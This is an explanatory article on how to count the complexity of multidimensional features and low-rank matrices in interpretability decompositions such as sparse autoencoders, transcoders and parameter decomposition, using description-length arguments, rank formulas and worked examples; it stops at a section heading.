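# How to count the complexity of multidimensional and low-rank units in neural network decompositions

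## Directions, subspaces and low-rank matrices as units of explanation

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a trained neural network by taking its internals apart. Most of its methods write the network's activity on an input, or its weights, as a sum of many small pieces, and look for the version of that sum in which each input needs only a few pieces. These pieces are called units, and a unit is active on an input if the method treats it as in use there. Counting active units is easy when every unit is a single direction, but hard when some units span two or more dimensions or are matrices that could be split further, because the count then depends on how much each of these units should add to it.

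### Vectors, subspaces and rank

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer and each token, the model's internal state is a list of numbers called the activation vector. This vector has 768 entries in the small four-layer model that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Geometrically, the vector is an arrow in 768-dimensional space, and a direction is a fixed pattern across the entries. A linear subspace is the set of all vectors formed by adding multiples of some fixed set of directions. Its dimension is the smallest number of directions needed to build it, which is one for a line and two for a plane.

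Weight matrices turn one vector into another. The simplest kind is the outer product of two vectors, $uv^\top$. It multiplies the input entry by entry with $v$, adds up the results to get a single number, and outputs $u$ scaled by that number. In the field's usual phrase it reads from $v$ and writes to $u$. Such a matrix has rank one. The rank of any matrix is the number of independent directions it can write to, which equals the fewest rank-one matrices that sum to it. Here is a matrix of rank two:

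$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2&0\\0&1&1\\1&3&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix has three rows, but the third is the sum of the other two, so every output lies in the plane spanned by $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$. For the input $(1,1,-1)$, the left-hand piece has coefficient $1+2=3$ and the right-hand piece has coefficient $1-1=0$, so the output $(3,0,3)$ comes from the left-hand piece alone. Deleting the right-hand piece would not change the output for this input.

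The rank is a fact about the matrix, but the split is a choice. The same matrix also equals

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&-1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

On the input $(1,1,-1)$ this version also needs one piece, but on $(2,-1,2)$ it needs both, where the original split needs one. Neither split is preferable on algebraic grounds, but if most inputs resemble these two, the original is better because it describes what happens on them with fewer pieces.

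### What the methods split

Single neurons make poor units. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text alike. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover those directions. It approximates an activation vector $x$ as

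$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where the $d_i$ are unit-length directions in a learned dictionary, $b$ is a constant offset and the coefficient $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly direction $i$ is present. An encoder computes the coefficients with one matrix, a bias and a ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then adds up the directions. Bricken and colleagues fitted dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions to a layer of 512 neurons. With more directions than neurons, endlessly many combinations rebuild the same vector, and what makes the problem solvable is the demand that few coefficients differ from zero.

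Two common measures of that demand are L0, which counts the nonzero coefficients, and L1, which adds up their absolute values. For the coefficients $(0,\,3,\,0,\,0.5)$, L0 is 2 and L1 is 3.5. L0 counts active units directly, but it changes only in jumps, so it gives gradient descent no usable slope. Standard SAE training therefore minimises squared reconstruction error plus a multiple of L1, and researchers report the average L0 afterwards. L1 can fall while L0 stays the same, for example when the 0.5 shrinks to 0.1.

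An SAE describes a state of the network. A transcoder describes a step, namely what an MLP does, the part of each layer that applies a matrix, a nonlinear function and a second matrix. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained wide, sparsely active stand-ins for the MLP:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

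A per-layer transcoder takes the MLP's input $x$ and is trained to predict the MLP's output, again with an L1 penalty on $z$. Each unit has an encoder vector, which reads from the input, and a decoder vector, which writes to the output. The unit therefore acts as a rank-one matrix plus a constant when it is on, and contributes nothing when it is off. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also uses per-layer transcoders, with 163,840 units each. A cross-layer transcoder reads the input of one MLP and predicts contributions to the outputs of all the MLPs downstream.

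Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights rather than its activations. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) looked for parts that add up to the original weights, with each part as simple as possible and only a few needed for any one input. If one part stores the fact that the sky is blue, in weights spread over several layers, deleting it should not change the output on inputs unrelated to the sky. Each part was as large as the whole network, so the method required a lot of computation. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) instead split each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, as in the example above, and left grouping them into larger components for a later step. They allowed more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, to accommodate superposition. A trained function gives each subcomponent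 a causal importance between 0 and 1 on each input, where 0 means that any fraction of it can be removed without changing the output. In the four-layer model of 2026, 9,972 subcomponents mattered on at least some of the data, and an average of 205 were needed at each token position.

All three methods are designed to keep the number of active units small, for much the same reason. Explaining a particular output means going through every active unit, so fewer units make a shorter explanation. Another argument is based on modularity, since a network that used all its parts equally on every input would have no separable parts to find. But Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) prefer fewer objects only "assuming the objects use a similar amount of computational machinery". The directions in an SAE's dictionary meet this condition by construction, since each is one vector of the same length. The condition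 fails when a plane is compared with a line, or a rank-five matrix with a rank-one matrix.

### Features with more than one dimension

Whether anyone needs units larger than a direction depends on what networks contain. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, defined a $d$-dimensional feature as a function that assigns $d$ numbers to each input in some set, the inputs on which the feature is active. On its own this would let anybody staple two unrelated directions together and announce a two-dimensional feature. So they added a test. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates divides them into two groups, $a$ and $b$, that satisfy at least one of these conditions:

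- The groups are statistically independent, so that $p(a,b)=p(a)\,p(b)$. The latitude and longitude of place names might behave this way.
- The feature is a mixture of cases that never occur together, and in one of the cases $b$ is always zero. Breeds of dog with one direction each would be an example, since a dog of one breed activates none of the other directions.

A feature is irreducible if it satisfies neither condition under any rotation and shift. The standard example is a set of points spread evenly around a circle. Their coordinates are dependent, since the vertical coordinate must be zero when the horizontal one is at its maximum, and at an extreme when the horizontal one is zero. Rotating the axes doesn't remove this dependence, because a rotated circle is the same circle. The feature isn't a mixture either, because a straight line meets a circle in at most two points.

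Engels and colleagues found such a circle by grouping similar SAE directions in two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and examining the activations each group reconstructed. One group reconstructed the days of the week in calendar order around a circle. The circle lay in the plane of the second and third principal components, the directions of second and third greatest variation in the data. The first component tracked intensity and appeared as the radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone. Real activations never meet the definition of irreducibility exactly, so in practice the test uses two graded scores, one for each way of being reducible. The weekday group ranked ninth on these scores among 1,000 groups in GPT-2.

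The circle also affects the models' answers. On 49 prompts of the form "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. Overwriting the circular coordinates in early layers and setting everything else to its average moved the answers almost as far as replacing the layer's whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 of the 49 right, so having the circle does not show that a model can calculate with it.

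In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah asked how a multidimensional feature differs from several one-dimensional features that happen to occur together, and suggested continuity as evidence. If the model placed midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday on the circle of days, that would favour a single multidimensional feature. Engels and colleagues saw phrases such as "very late on Monday" drift towards the next day. In *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim reproduced the drift in Llama-3.1-8B but found it to be little evidence of continuity. Clock times shifted a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equal push along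 a direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours. In ordinary web text, the days also formed seven clusters with gaps between them, after the researchers subtracted the shift that each context gives to all seven days.

The result from Gupta and colleagues is consistent with the plane and the calendar order, but not with the idea that the arcs carry meaning, at least for weekdays, which are a discrete concept. They leave continuous concepts such as colour to later work. Their result also exposes a weakness in the definition of irreducibility. Under a literal reading of the definition, seven exact points at the corners of a heptagon are a mixture, because a line through any two corners holds two sevenths of the probability and misses the rest. The weekday plane comes out as nearly irreducible only on the graded scores, and Engels and colleagues note that continuity would have improved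 one of those scores.

"Dimension" can mean two things in this example. The circle spans a two-dimensional subspace, but the circle itself is a one-dimensional curve, since the angle alone fixes a point on it. If only the seven days ever occur, the set of points in use has dimension zero. Intensity adds one more number, as it does for an ordinary direction.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, tracks the number of characters since the last line break. The model represents the count along a one-dimensional curve that twists through a six-dimensional subspace, which captures 95% of the variation among the average activations for 150 different counts. Ten dictionary directions also describe the curve well, and for most counts, two of them are active. The complexity of this one object might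 therefore be one, two or six, depending on whether one counts the curve, the active directions or the dimensions of the subspace.

### One unit, two, or something between

Take the token "Wednesday" and the weekday plane. Is the active unit one thing, two things or something between?

Suppose a method counts each active direction, so the plane containing the weekday heptagon counts as two. With any pair of axes through the heptagon's centre, at least five of the seven days need both directions, because each axis can pass through at most one corner. A dictionary with one direction for each day needs only one active direction at a time. A method that minimises active directions will therefore select the seven directions, and the plane won't appear among its units. This is a small case of feature splitting. Engels and colleagues use the same reasoning to predict that an SAE will avoid the two-direction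 solution. If the weekdays really are seven separate states, the seven directions describe which day is present reasonably well, but the calendar order appears only in the angles between them, so a researcher has to examine those angles to find it.

A method can instead count a whole subspace as one unit. The weekday plane then adds no more to the total than a single day's direction, and the circle can stay in one piece. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, built an SAE that limits the number of active subspaces on each input instead of the number of active directions. In Mistral 7B, two of its subspaces made the dominant contributions to the months of the year, which an ordinary SAE had spread over 12 directions. If the number of subspaces were the only thing penalized, an unrelated third direction, such as one for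 Polish surnames, could join the weekday plane without raising the total. In the extreme case, the entire activation space would be accepted as one unit that is always active, for a total of one. Dalili and Mahdavi therefore also penalize the nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values), which discourages extra directions by holding down the rank of each subspace. Parameter decomposition has the same problem, because without some requirement for simplicity, the whole network would qualify as a single component.

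An intermediate approach would count the plane once, then add an amount for the position inside it. That amount should depend on how precisely the position must be specified, so picking one of seven days would add less than picking an arbitrary angle. The natural unit is bits, under the minimum description length principle, which says that the best description of the data is the one that takes the fewest bits in total.

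The same puzzle arises for weights. A network could step two days forward by rotating the weekday plane two sevenths of a turn. This rotation is one operation, but its matrix has rank two, so a method that uses rank-one subcomponents needs at least two of them to represent it.

Existing methods answer with five charging rules:

- a charge for each active direction, as in ordinary SAEs and transcoders;
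- a charge for each active subspace, as in the SAE of Dalili and Mahdavi, who combine it with a separate penalty on the subspace's rank;
- a charge for each gated linear map, as in the sparse mixtures of linear transforms that Anthropic proposed in its Transformer Circuits Thread as a replacement for MLPs;
- a charge for each rank, as in the work of Braun and colleagues, who set out to minimise the summed ranks of the matrices in the active components;
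- a charge that rises with how often a unit is used across the data, which Bushnaq and colleagues added in 2026 to break up subcomponents that do several unrelated jobs.

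## The bits needed to name, locate and store a unit

Comparing the five charging rules requires a common unit, and information theory supplies the bit. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and the length of a description is the number of bits a sender must transmit for a receiver to rebuild the thing described. Jorma Rissanen introduced the minimum description length (MDL) principle in a 1978 paper. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, credit the same paper with the two-part code, in which the sender transmits a model and then the data encoded with that model's help. A richer model lengthens the first part and shortens the second. The best code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for an event of probability $p$, so an event that happens one time in eight takes three bits.

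Zemel and Hinton, in *Developing Population Codes By Minimizing Description Length*, applied this to neural networks and split the total into the bits for each input's code, the bits for the model that turns codes back into inputs, and the bits that correct the remaining errors. When the model is a dictionary of units, the code for an input has to convey which units are active and where the activation lies inside each of them. Over $N$ inputs the total is

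$$L = L_{\text{storage}} + \sum_{t=1}^{N}\big(L_{\text{index}}(t)+L_{\text{coordinate}}(t)+L_{\text{error}}(t)\big)$$

Index bits specify which units are active, coordinate bits specify where the activation lies inside those units, and storage bits describe the units themselves. Two decompositions can be compared fairly only if they leave the same error.

### Naming the active units

If one of $K$ units is active, a fixed-length code needs $\log_2 K$ bits to name it, for example 13 bits for 8,192 units. If some units are active more often than others, a code fitted to their frequencies uses fewer bits on average. Naming a unit that is active on a fraction $f$ of inputs then takes $-\log_2 f$ bits, which is 1 bit when $f$ is one half and about 10 bits when $f$ is one in a thousand. If $s$ units are active at once, naming the set takes $\log_2\binom{K}{s}$ bits, because there are $\binom{K}{s}$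 possible sets of that size.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, use a simpler upper bound for SAEs, $s(b+\log_2 K)$, where $b$ is the number of bits per coefficient. A public SAE for GPT-2 has 25,000 directions, of which 65 are active per token. At 7 bits per coefficient, the bound is 1,405 bits per token, about 950 of which identify the active directions. Those 950 bits also encode the order in which the directions are listed, which the receiver doesn't need. Identifying the set without an order takes only 647 bits. Ramírez and Sapiro (2011), in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, encode the unordered set this way for image patches, after using $\log_2 K$ bits (15 for the GPT-2 dictionary) to state how many units are active.

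The result is about 10 bits per active unit. A frequency code gives the same figure. If each of the 25,000 directions is active independently on 65 out of 25,000 tokens, identifying an active direction takes 8.6 bits, and encoding the inactive ones adds 1.4 bits per active direction. As long as few units are active, the number of index bits is nearly proportional to the number of active units, so L0 is a fair proxy for index bits within one dictionary. L0 is a poor guide for choosing between dictionaries because it leaves out the size of $K$.

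Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate this with two extremes. One is to send GPT-2's 768 activation entries directly, which takes 5,376 bits at 7 bits each. The other is a dictionary with one direction for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, which brings L0 down to 1. They report 13,993 bits per token for this dictionary, but they got this by multiplying the 7 bits for the coefficient by the 1,999 bits for the index. Their formula adds the two, which gives 2,006 bits. The SAE's description is still the shortest of the three, although it explains only 93% of the variance and the other two are exact. The dictionary would also need $50{,}257^{128}$ entries, and the formula does not count the bits needed to store them.

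### Locating the activation inside a unit

A point in an $r$-dimensional unit has $r$ coordinates, so specifying it at $b$ bits per coordinate takes $rb$ bits. The size of $b$ depends on how widely a coordinate varies compared with the precision the receiver needs. A coordinate with 128 distinguishable levels takes 7 bits, and halving the step between levels adds 1 bit to every coordinate. As Zemel and Hinton point out, a coordinate that has the same value on every input takes no bits.

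In the weekday plane, an angle to the nearest degree takes $\log_2 360 = 8.5$ bits, but one of seven days takes only $\log_2 7 = 2.8$. If the dictionary has a direction for each day instead of a plane, the same 2.8 bits go into the index. Suppose the plane is active with frequency $f$ and the days are equally common. Naming the plane and then the day takes $-\log_2 f + \log_2 7$ bits. Naming the day's own direction, which has frequency $f/7$, takes $-\log_2(f/7)$ bits, which is the same number. Intensity adds one coordinate either way. L0 is therefore lower for the seven directions even though both options send the same number of bits per input. The two options do differ in storage, and the gap widens if the dictionary must represent arbitrary angles, since 360 separate directions take 180 times as many numbers as the two directions that span the plane.

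A unit can also need fewer coordinates than it has dimensions. Zemel and Hinton trained a network with 100 hidden units on images of a shape in varying positions. Each hidden unit had a learned location in a two-dimensional space, and training pushed the activities to form a bump of standard shape in that space. Instead of 100 separate activities, the sender can then transmit the two coordinates of the bump's centre, plus a correction where the activities depart from the standard shape. Similarly, the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku lies on a curve in six dimensions. A receiver who knows the curve can find one of 150 counts with 7.2 bits, while six coordinates at 7 bits each would take 42, but the shape of the curve must also be stored.

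What a larger unit saves on each input is names, because several coordinates share one. Dhillon, Foster and Ungar (2011), in *Minimum Description Length Penalization for Group and Multi-Task Sparse Learning*, worked out the bits for a problem with 2,000 candidate features and 20 related prediction tasks, in which a selected feature needs a 2-bit coefficient for each task that uses it. They compared three codes:

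| Tasks that use the feature | New name for each coefficient | One name, all 20 coefficients | One name, then a list of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0 bits | 51.0 bits | 18.4 bits |
| 5 | 64.8 bits | 51.0 bits | 39.8 bits |
| 20 | 259.3 bits | 51.0 bits | 59.7 bits |

A shared name takes a fifth as many bits as separate names when all 20 coefficients matter, but four times as many when only one does. With the first two codes, separate names take fewer bits for up to three tasks. Similarly, a single index for a subspace saves bits if the activation usually has sizeable components along several of its dimensions, and wastes them if it usually has a sizeable component along only one at a time.

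### Storing the unit

An $m\times n$ matrix has $mn$ entries, but it takes fewer numbers to specify if its rank $r$ is low. Any such matrix is a product $UV$, where $U$ has $r$ columns and $V$ has $r$ rows, so the two factors contain $r(m+n)$ numbers. This overcounts. For any invertible $r\times r$ matrix $G$, the factors $UG$ and $G^{-1}V$ have the same product as $U$ and $V$, and the $r^2$ numbers in $G$ make no difference to the matrix. That leaves

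$$r(m+n-r)$$

Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, give the same expression for the dimension of the set of matrices with rank at most $r$. For a 768 by 768 matrix it compares with a strictly linear charge of 1,535 per rank as follows:

| Rank | Numbers needed | Linear charge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,535 | 1,535 |
| 2 | 3,068 | 3,070 |
| 64 | 94,208 | 98,240 |
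| 384 | 442,368 | 589,440 |
| 768 | 589,824 | 1,178,880 |

Each further rank adds fewer numbers than the one before, from 1,533 for the second to one for the 768th. An estimate proportional to rank is therefore almost exact at low rank but almost twice the correct value at full rank.

The linear charge includes $r(r-1)$ extra numbers, which record one particular split of the matrix into rank-one pieces. The 3 by 3 matrix of rank two in the previous section needs 8 numbers, while either of its two splits needs 10. If the pieces switch on and off separately, the receiver has to know the split, and the linear charge is correct. The extra numbers are unnecessary if the pieces are always active together.

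Specifying an $r$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional activation space takes $r(d-r)$ numbers. For $d=768$, that is 767 numbers for a line and 1,532 for a plane.

### How precise each number has to be

A number with endless digits would take endless bits, so the sender has to round. Rounding to a grid with step $\delta$ costs about $-\log_2\delta$ bits per parameter. It also shifts the parameter away from its best value, and near that value the fit worsens with the square of the shift. Over $N$ data points, the sum of the two costs is roughly

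$$-\log_2\delta + cN\delta^2$$

for some constant $c$. The minimum lies at a step proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where the parameter costs $\tfrac12\log_2 N$ bits plus a constant.

Tossing a coin illustrates why this is reasonable. After 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the observed share of heads has a standard error of half a percentage point, so a grid with steps of one percentage point is about as fine as the data can justify. Naming one of its 100 steps takes 6.6 bits, which is half of $\log_2 10{,}000$. Grünwald and Roos report the matching theoretical result, that the complexity of this one-parameter model is within a constant of $\tfrac12\log N$. The same term appears in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for choosing between statistical models, which penalizes a model with $d$ parameters by $\tfrac{d}{2}\log N$. Ramírez and Sapiro also round their dictionary entries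 to steps of $1/\sqrt N$.

A matrix of rank $r$ therefore takes about $\tfrac12\,r(m+n-r)\log_2 N$ bits to store. At a million data points, a 768 by 768 matrix takes about 15,300 bits at rank one and 30,600 at rank two. At a billion data points, the rank-one matrix takes about 22,900 bits, or half as much again. Only inputs that bear on a parameter count towards $N$, so rarely active units justify less precision. The rule applies to parameters used to predict data. Storing an exact copy of the weights requires every digit that the network uses.

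### Ranks that a model allows but does not need

The figure of $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 N$ bits per number assumes that every parameter has its own effect on the predictions, which isn't true of neural networks or low-rank factors. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory handles such cases by replacing half the parameter count with the learning coefficient, $\lambda$. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) derives the resulting code length for two-part codes. The sender and receiver share an architecture, and the sender only names a region of parameter space in which every setting predicts as well as the best one to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Naming a region that fills a fraction $V$ of the space takes $-\log_2 V$ bits. If $V$ shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, and $\varepsilon$ is about $1/N$, the number of bits is $\lambda\log_2 N$,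 apart from smaller terms.

In an ordinary model with $d$ parameters, the region is an ellipsoid whose volume shrinks like $\varepsilon^{d/2}$, which gives the classical cost. If some parameter has no effect, the region is unbounded in that direction. The volume then shrinks more slowly, so $\lambda$ is smaller and the description is shorter.

Aoyagi and Watanabe worked out $\lambda$ in 2005 for reduced-rank regression, which predicts several outputs from several inputs through a matrix of limited rank. This was a rare success, since, as Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, notes, exact values exist for specific models but a broadly applicable method does not. Drton and Plummer list the values for five outputs and three inputs, including these:

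| Rank the model allows | Half of $r(m+n-r)$ | $\lambda$ if the true rank is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 5.5 |

When the model allows exactly the rank that the data require, $\lambda$ is half of $r(m+n-r)$, so the count from the previous pages stands. The theory lowers the count only for ranks that the model allows and the data don't need. At a million data points, allowing rank three when the data need only rank one adds 40 bits, where the parameter count would add 80. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) describes a later result by Aoyagi for products of several matrices, where $\lambda$ again depends on the rank of the product and tends to fall as the number of matrices grows.

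Drton and Plummer point out that the right penalty depends on the true rank, which is what a researcher is trying to find. Their solution averages over the possible true ranks. It also corrects the ordinary criterion's known tendency to choose ranks that are too small, which arises because that criterion applies the full penalty to unused ranks.

The true $\lambda$ of a large transformer is unknown. Urdshals and colleagues estimated it for checkpoints of the Pythia language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and measured how coarsely they could round the weights before the loss rose by 0.5. Checkpoints with larger estimates needed finer rounding, and the relation was nearly linear over a large part of training ($R^2=0.98$). The estimates are sensitive to the procedure's settings, so the experiment supports using $\lambda$ to rank models by complexity more than it supports any particular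 number of bits.

### Choosing a rank by total length

In *Low-Rank Data Modeling via the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Ramírez and Sapiro (2011) used description length to choose a rank in practice. They arranged surveillance video as a matrix $Y$ with one frame per column and wrote $Y=X+E$, where $X$ is a low-rank background and $E$ contains the people passing by. An unchanging background would have rank one, but changes in lighting, shadows and reflections raise the rank, and no theory gives the right value in advance.

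Ramírez and Sapiro's code for $X$ starts from the singular value decomposition, $X=U\Sigma V^\top$, in which $U$ and $V$ each have $k$ perpendicular columns of unit length and $\Sigma$ contains $k$ positive scale factors. In the general version, the sender encodes each column as a point on a sphere. Each column must be perpendicular to all earlier ones, so it lies on a smaller sphere and has one fewer free number than the column before it. The free numbers in $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ total $k(m+n-k)$, which includes the $-k^2$ term that a penalty linear in $k$ misses. To set the precision, the sender starts with steps of $1/\sqrt m$ for $U$ and $1/\sqrt n$ for $V$ and halves them until the total length stops falling. For the videos, Ramírez and Sapiro shortened the code further by predicting each entry from its neighbours in the image or in time and encoding only the prediction errors.

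They then ran a robust form of principal component analysis with progressively weaker penalties on rank, encoded each pair of $X$ and $E$, and kept the pair with the shortest total encoding. The chosen $X$ had rank 10 for a video of a lobby where somebody turns off the lights, and rank 7 for a video of a shopping mall. In the mall video, most of the components after the first captured people who had stood still for a while. Including these people in $X$ shortened the description, although a viewer would hardly call them background.

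The chosen rank also depends on the code. *Low-Rank Matrix Recovery from Noise via An MDL Framework-Based Atomic Norm* (Qin, Xian and colleagues, 2020) counts the bits for each rank-one piece separately. On an 80-frame lobby video, its method gave rank 1, while standard robust principal component analysis gave rank 7 and left ghost images in the background.

### What the reader already has

A sender never has to transmit what the receiver already knows. Dhillon and colleagues, for example, assume that both sides have the input data, so their sender transmits only a regression model and its errors. Likewise, the bits needed to name, locate or store a unit count only when the receiver doesn't already have the information they encode.

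For example, a dictionary might have 8,192 units, each a linear map on a 768-dimensional space, with 7 bits per coordinate and weights stored at the precision suited to a million data points. A reader who has the dictionary and wants to know the activation a unit contributes needs the unit's name and its coordinates. A reader who also has the layer's input $x$ needs only the name, because they can compute the coordinate of a rank-one unit $uv^\top$ as $v^\top x$, or multiply $x$ by the whole matrix for a unit of higher rank. A reader who has neither the dictionary nor the input needs the weights before they can interpret a name or coordinate.

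| The reader has | The reader needs | Rank one | Rank two |
|---|---|---|---|
| the dictionary | index and coordinates | 20 bits | 27 bits |
| the dictionary and the input | index | 13 bits | 13 bits |
| nothing | the unit's weights, then the rest | 15,300 bits, then 20 | 30,600 bits, then 27 |

The second dimension increases the number of bits by a third for the first reader, adds none for the second, and doubles the number for the third. Counting complexity by direction, by unit or by rank can therefore be reasonable, depending on the reader.

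If the second reader has both the input and the function that decides which units are active, such as an SAE's encoder, they can work out the names too and need no message. Counting bits for the index makes sense when the reader can apply a unit but cannot tell when it is active.

### Paying for storage once or at each use

The sender must transmit indices and coordinates for every input, but the dictionary only once if the receiver keeps it. Ayonrinde and colleagues conclude that the codes account for most of the total bits when the dataset is large. In their GPT-2 example, the dictionary contains about 19 million numbers. At a million tokens, the dictionary takes about 190 million bits, while the codes take at most 1.4 billion. At a billion tokens, the dictionary takes 0.02% as many bits as the codes.

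The same comparison works for a single unit. Raising the rank of a 768 by 768 map from one to two adds 1,533 numbers to store and one 7-bit coordinate to send at each use. If the stored precision grows with the number of uses, then after about 1,100 uses the extra coordinates, which locate the activation, take more bits in total than the extra stored numbers.

The result is quite different if the reader keeps nothing from one input to the next, because the sender must then transmit a unit again at every use. Braun and colleagues' target, the summed ranks of the components active on an input, counts storage this way, since a large component adds its full size to the total on every input that needs it. The difference between sending a unit once and sending it at every use matters most for common units. If the sender transmits a rank-one unit once, storage takes 7.6 bits per use for a unit with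 a thousand uses and 0.015 bits per use for a unit with a million. Transmitting the unit with a million uses again each time takes 15,300 bits per use.

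## Charging for each active direction in sparse autoencoders

An ordinary SAE penalizes each active direction, through L0 or L1, but doesn't count the bits needed to specify which directions are active. If a feature spans $d$ dimensions, a dictionary with a basis for it usually needs $d$ active directions to reconstruct it. A dictionary with thousands of directions in the same subspace may need only one, because one of them always lies close to the activation. By L0, the second dictionary's description is $d$ times simpler.

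### A circle under L0 and L1

Take a circle of fixed radius in a plane, with every angle equally likely. Two perpendicular directions used together rebuild every point exactly, at an L0 of 2. Now suppose that only one direction may be active, with a positive or negative coefficient. If $N$ directions are evenly spaced, neighbouring lines are $\pi/N$ apart and the worst point lies at an angle of $\pi/2N$ from the nearest line. Its error, as a fraction of the radius, is $\sin(\pi/2N)$. Getting this below 0.1 takes 16 directions, and getting it below 0.01 takes 158. (SAEs with a ReLU have no negative coefficients. They would need 32 and 315 directions with one active, or at least three with two active.)

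L0 is 1 for the large dictionary at either level of error and 2 for the small one. The bits per input are as follows, given that the circle is active:

| Largest relative error | Directions, one active | Bits for name and sign | Directions, two active | Bits for two separate coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 5.0 | 2 | 7.8 |
| 0.01 | 158 | 8.3 | 2 | 14.3 |

The code for the small dictionary is wasteful because it reserves messages for every pair of coordinates, and most pairs don't lie on the circle. This is the only reason the large dictionary seems to use fewer bits here too. A receiver who knows the shape needs only an angle, which takes 5.0 bits if rounded to one of 32 positions, or 8.3 bits for one of 316. As with the weekdays, the larger dictionary saves nothing per input over a well-coded plane.

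L1 behaves differently because it depends on where the axes point. With two perpendicular directions, the coefficients add up to the radius when the point lies on an axis and to $\sqrt2$ times the radius when it lies halfway between. The average over the circle is $4/\pi$, or about 1.27, times the radius. In $d$ dimensions, the maximum is $\sqrt d$ times the radius. Adding directions inside the plane lowers the average without causing any error, to 1.055 times the radius with four evenly spaced directions and 1.003 with sixteen, but the total can't fall below 1 times the radius. Redundant directions therefore reduce L1 too, but the first few account for nearly all of the reduction, while L0 falls from 2 to 1 only once the dictionary is dense enough for one direction to represent a point accurately enough by itself.

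### How fast the dictionary has to grow

Dalili and Mahdavi generalise the circle calculation. They consider a $d$-dimensional feature at a fixed strength $t$, so that its activations lie on a sphere of radius $t$ inside its subspace, and they ask how many directions a dictionary needs if at most $k$ may be active and the error may not exceed $\varepsilon$. If $k$ is smaller than $d$ and $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the number $N$ satisfies

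$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $C$ does not depend on the error. For the circle, $d=2$ and $k=1$, so the exponent is 1 and a tenfold smaller error takes ten times as many directions, in line with the step from 16 to 158.

The proof compares areas. Any $k$ directions span a subspace of at most $k$ dimensions, and the points of the sphere within $\varepsilon$ of that subspace form a band whose area is proportional to $(\varepsilon/t)^{d-k}$. There are at most $kN^k$ ways to choose $k$ or fewer directions from a dictionary of $N$, and the bands from all these choices must together cover the feature. Hence $kN^k(\varepsilon/t)^{d-k}$ must be above some constant, and taking the $k$-th root gives the bound.

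The growth depends strongly on how far $k$ falls short of $d$. For a 16-dimensional feature:

| Active directions allowed | Exponent | Growth of the bound when the error falls tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | $10^{15}$ times |
| 4 | 3 | 1,000 times |
| 8 | 1 | 10 times |
| 12 | 1/3 | 2.2 times |
| 15 | 1/15 | 1.2 times |
| 16 | none | no growth, since a basis is exact |

Dalili and Mahdavi also studied the case of one active direction in GPT-2. They took 726 SAE reconstructions of words about time, which needed ten dimensions to capture 90% of their variance, and approximated each with the best single decoder direction from a pool. The largest error fell only slowly as the pool grew. This is expected with an exponent of 9, since halving the error then multiplies the bound by 512.

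The theorem applies only when the feature's activations fill at least a small patch of the sphere and $k$ is smaller than $d$. Gupta and colleagues describe the weekdays in ordinary text as seven tight clusters, which don't fill a patch, and seven directions cover them with little error. As for the second condition, an SAE that allows 120 active directions per token can easily use two of them for a plane. An extension of the theorem covers inputs with noise and several features at once, but there $k$ counts every active direction on the input, so the limit for the whole input has to be below the dimension of one feature. For features of two to ten dimensions, practical SAEs have limits far above that. The covering theorem shows how many directions splitting takes, but something else must explain why an SAE with enough active directions would split a plane at all.

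### Why an L1 penalty adds directions

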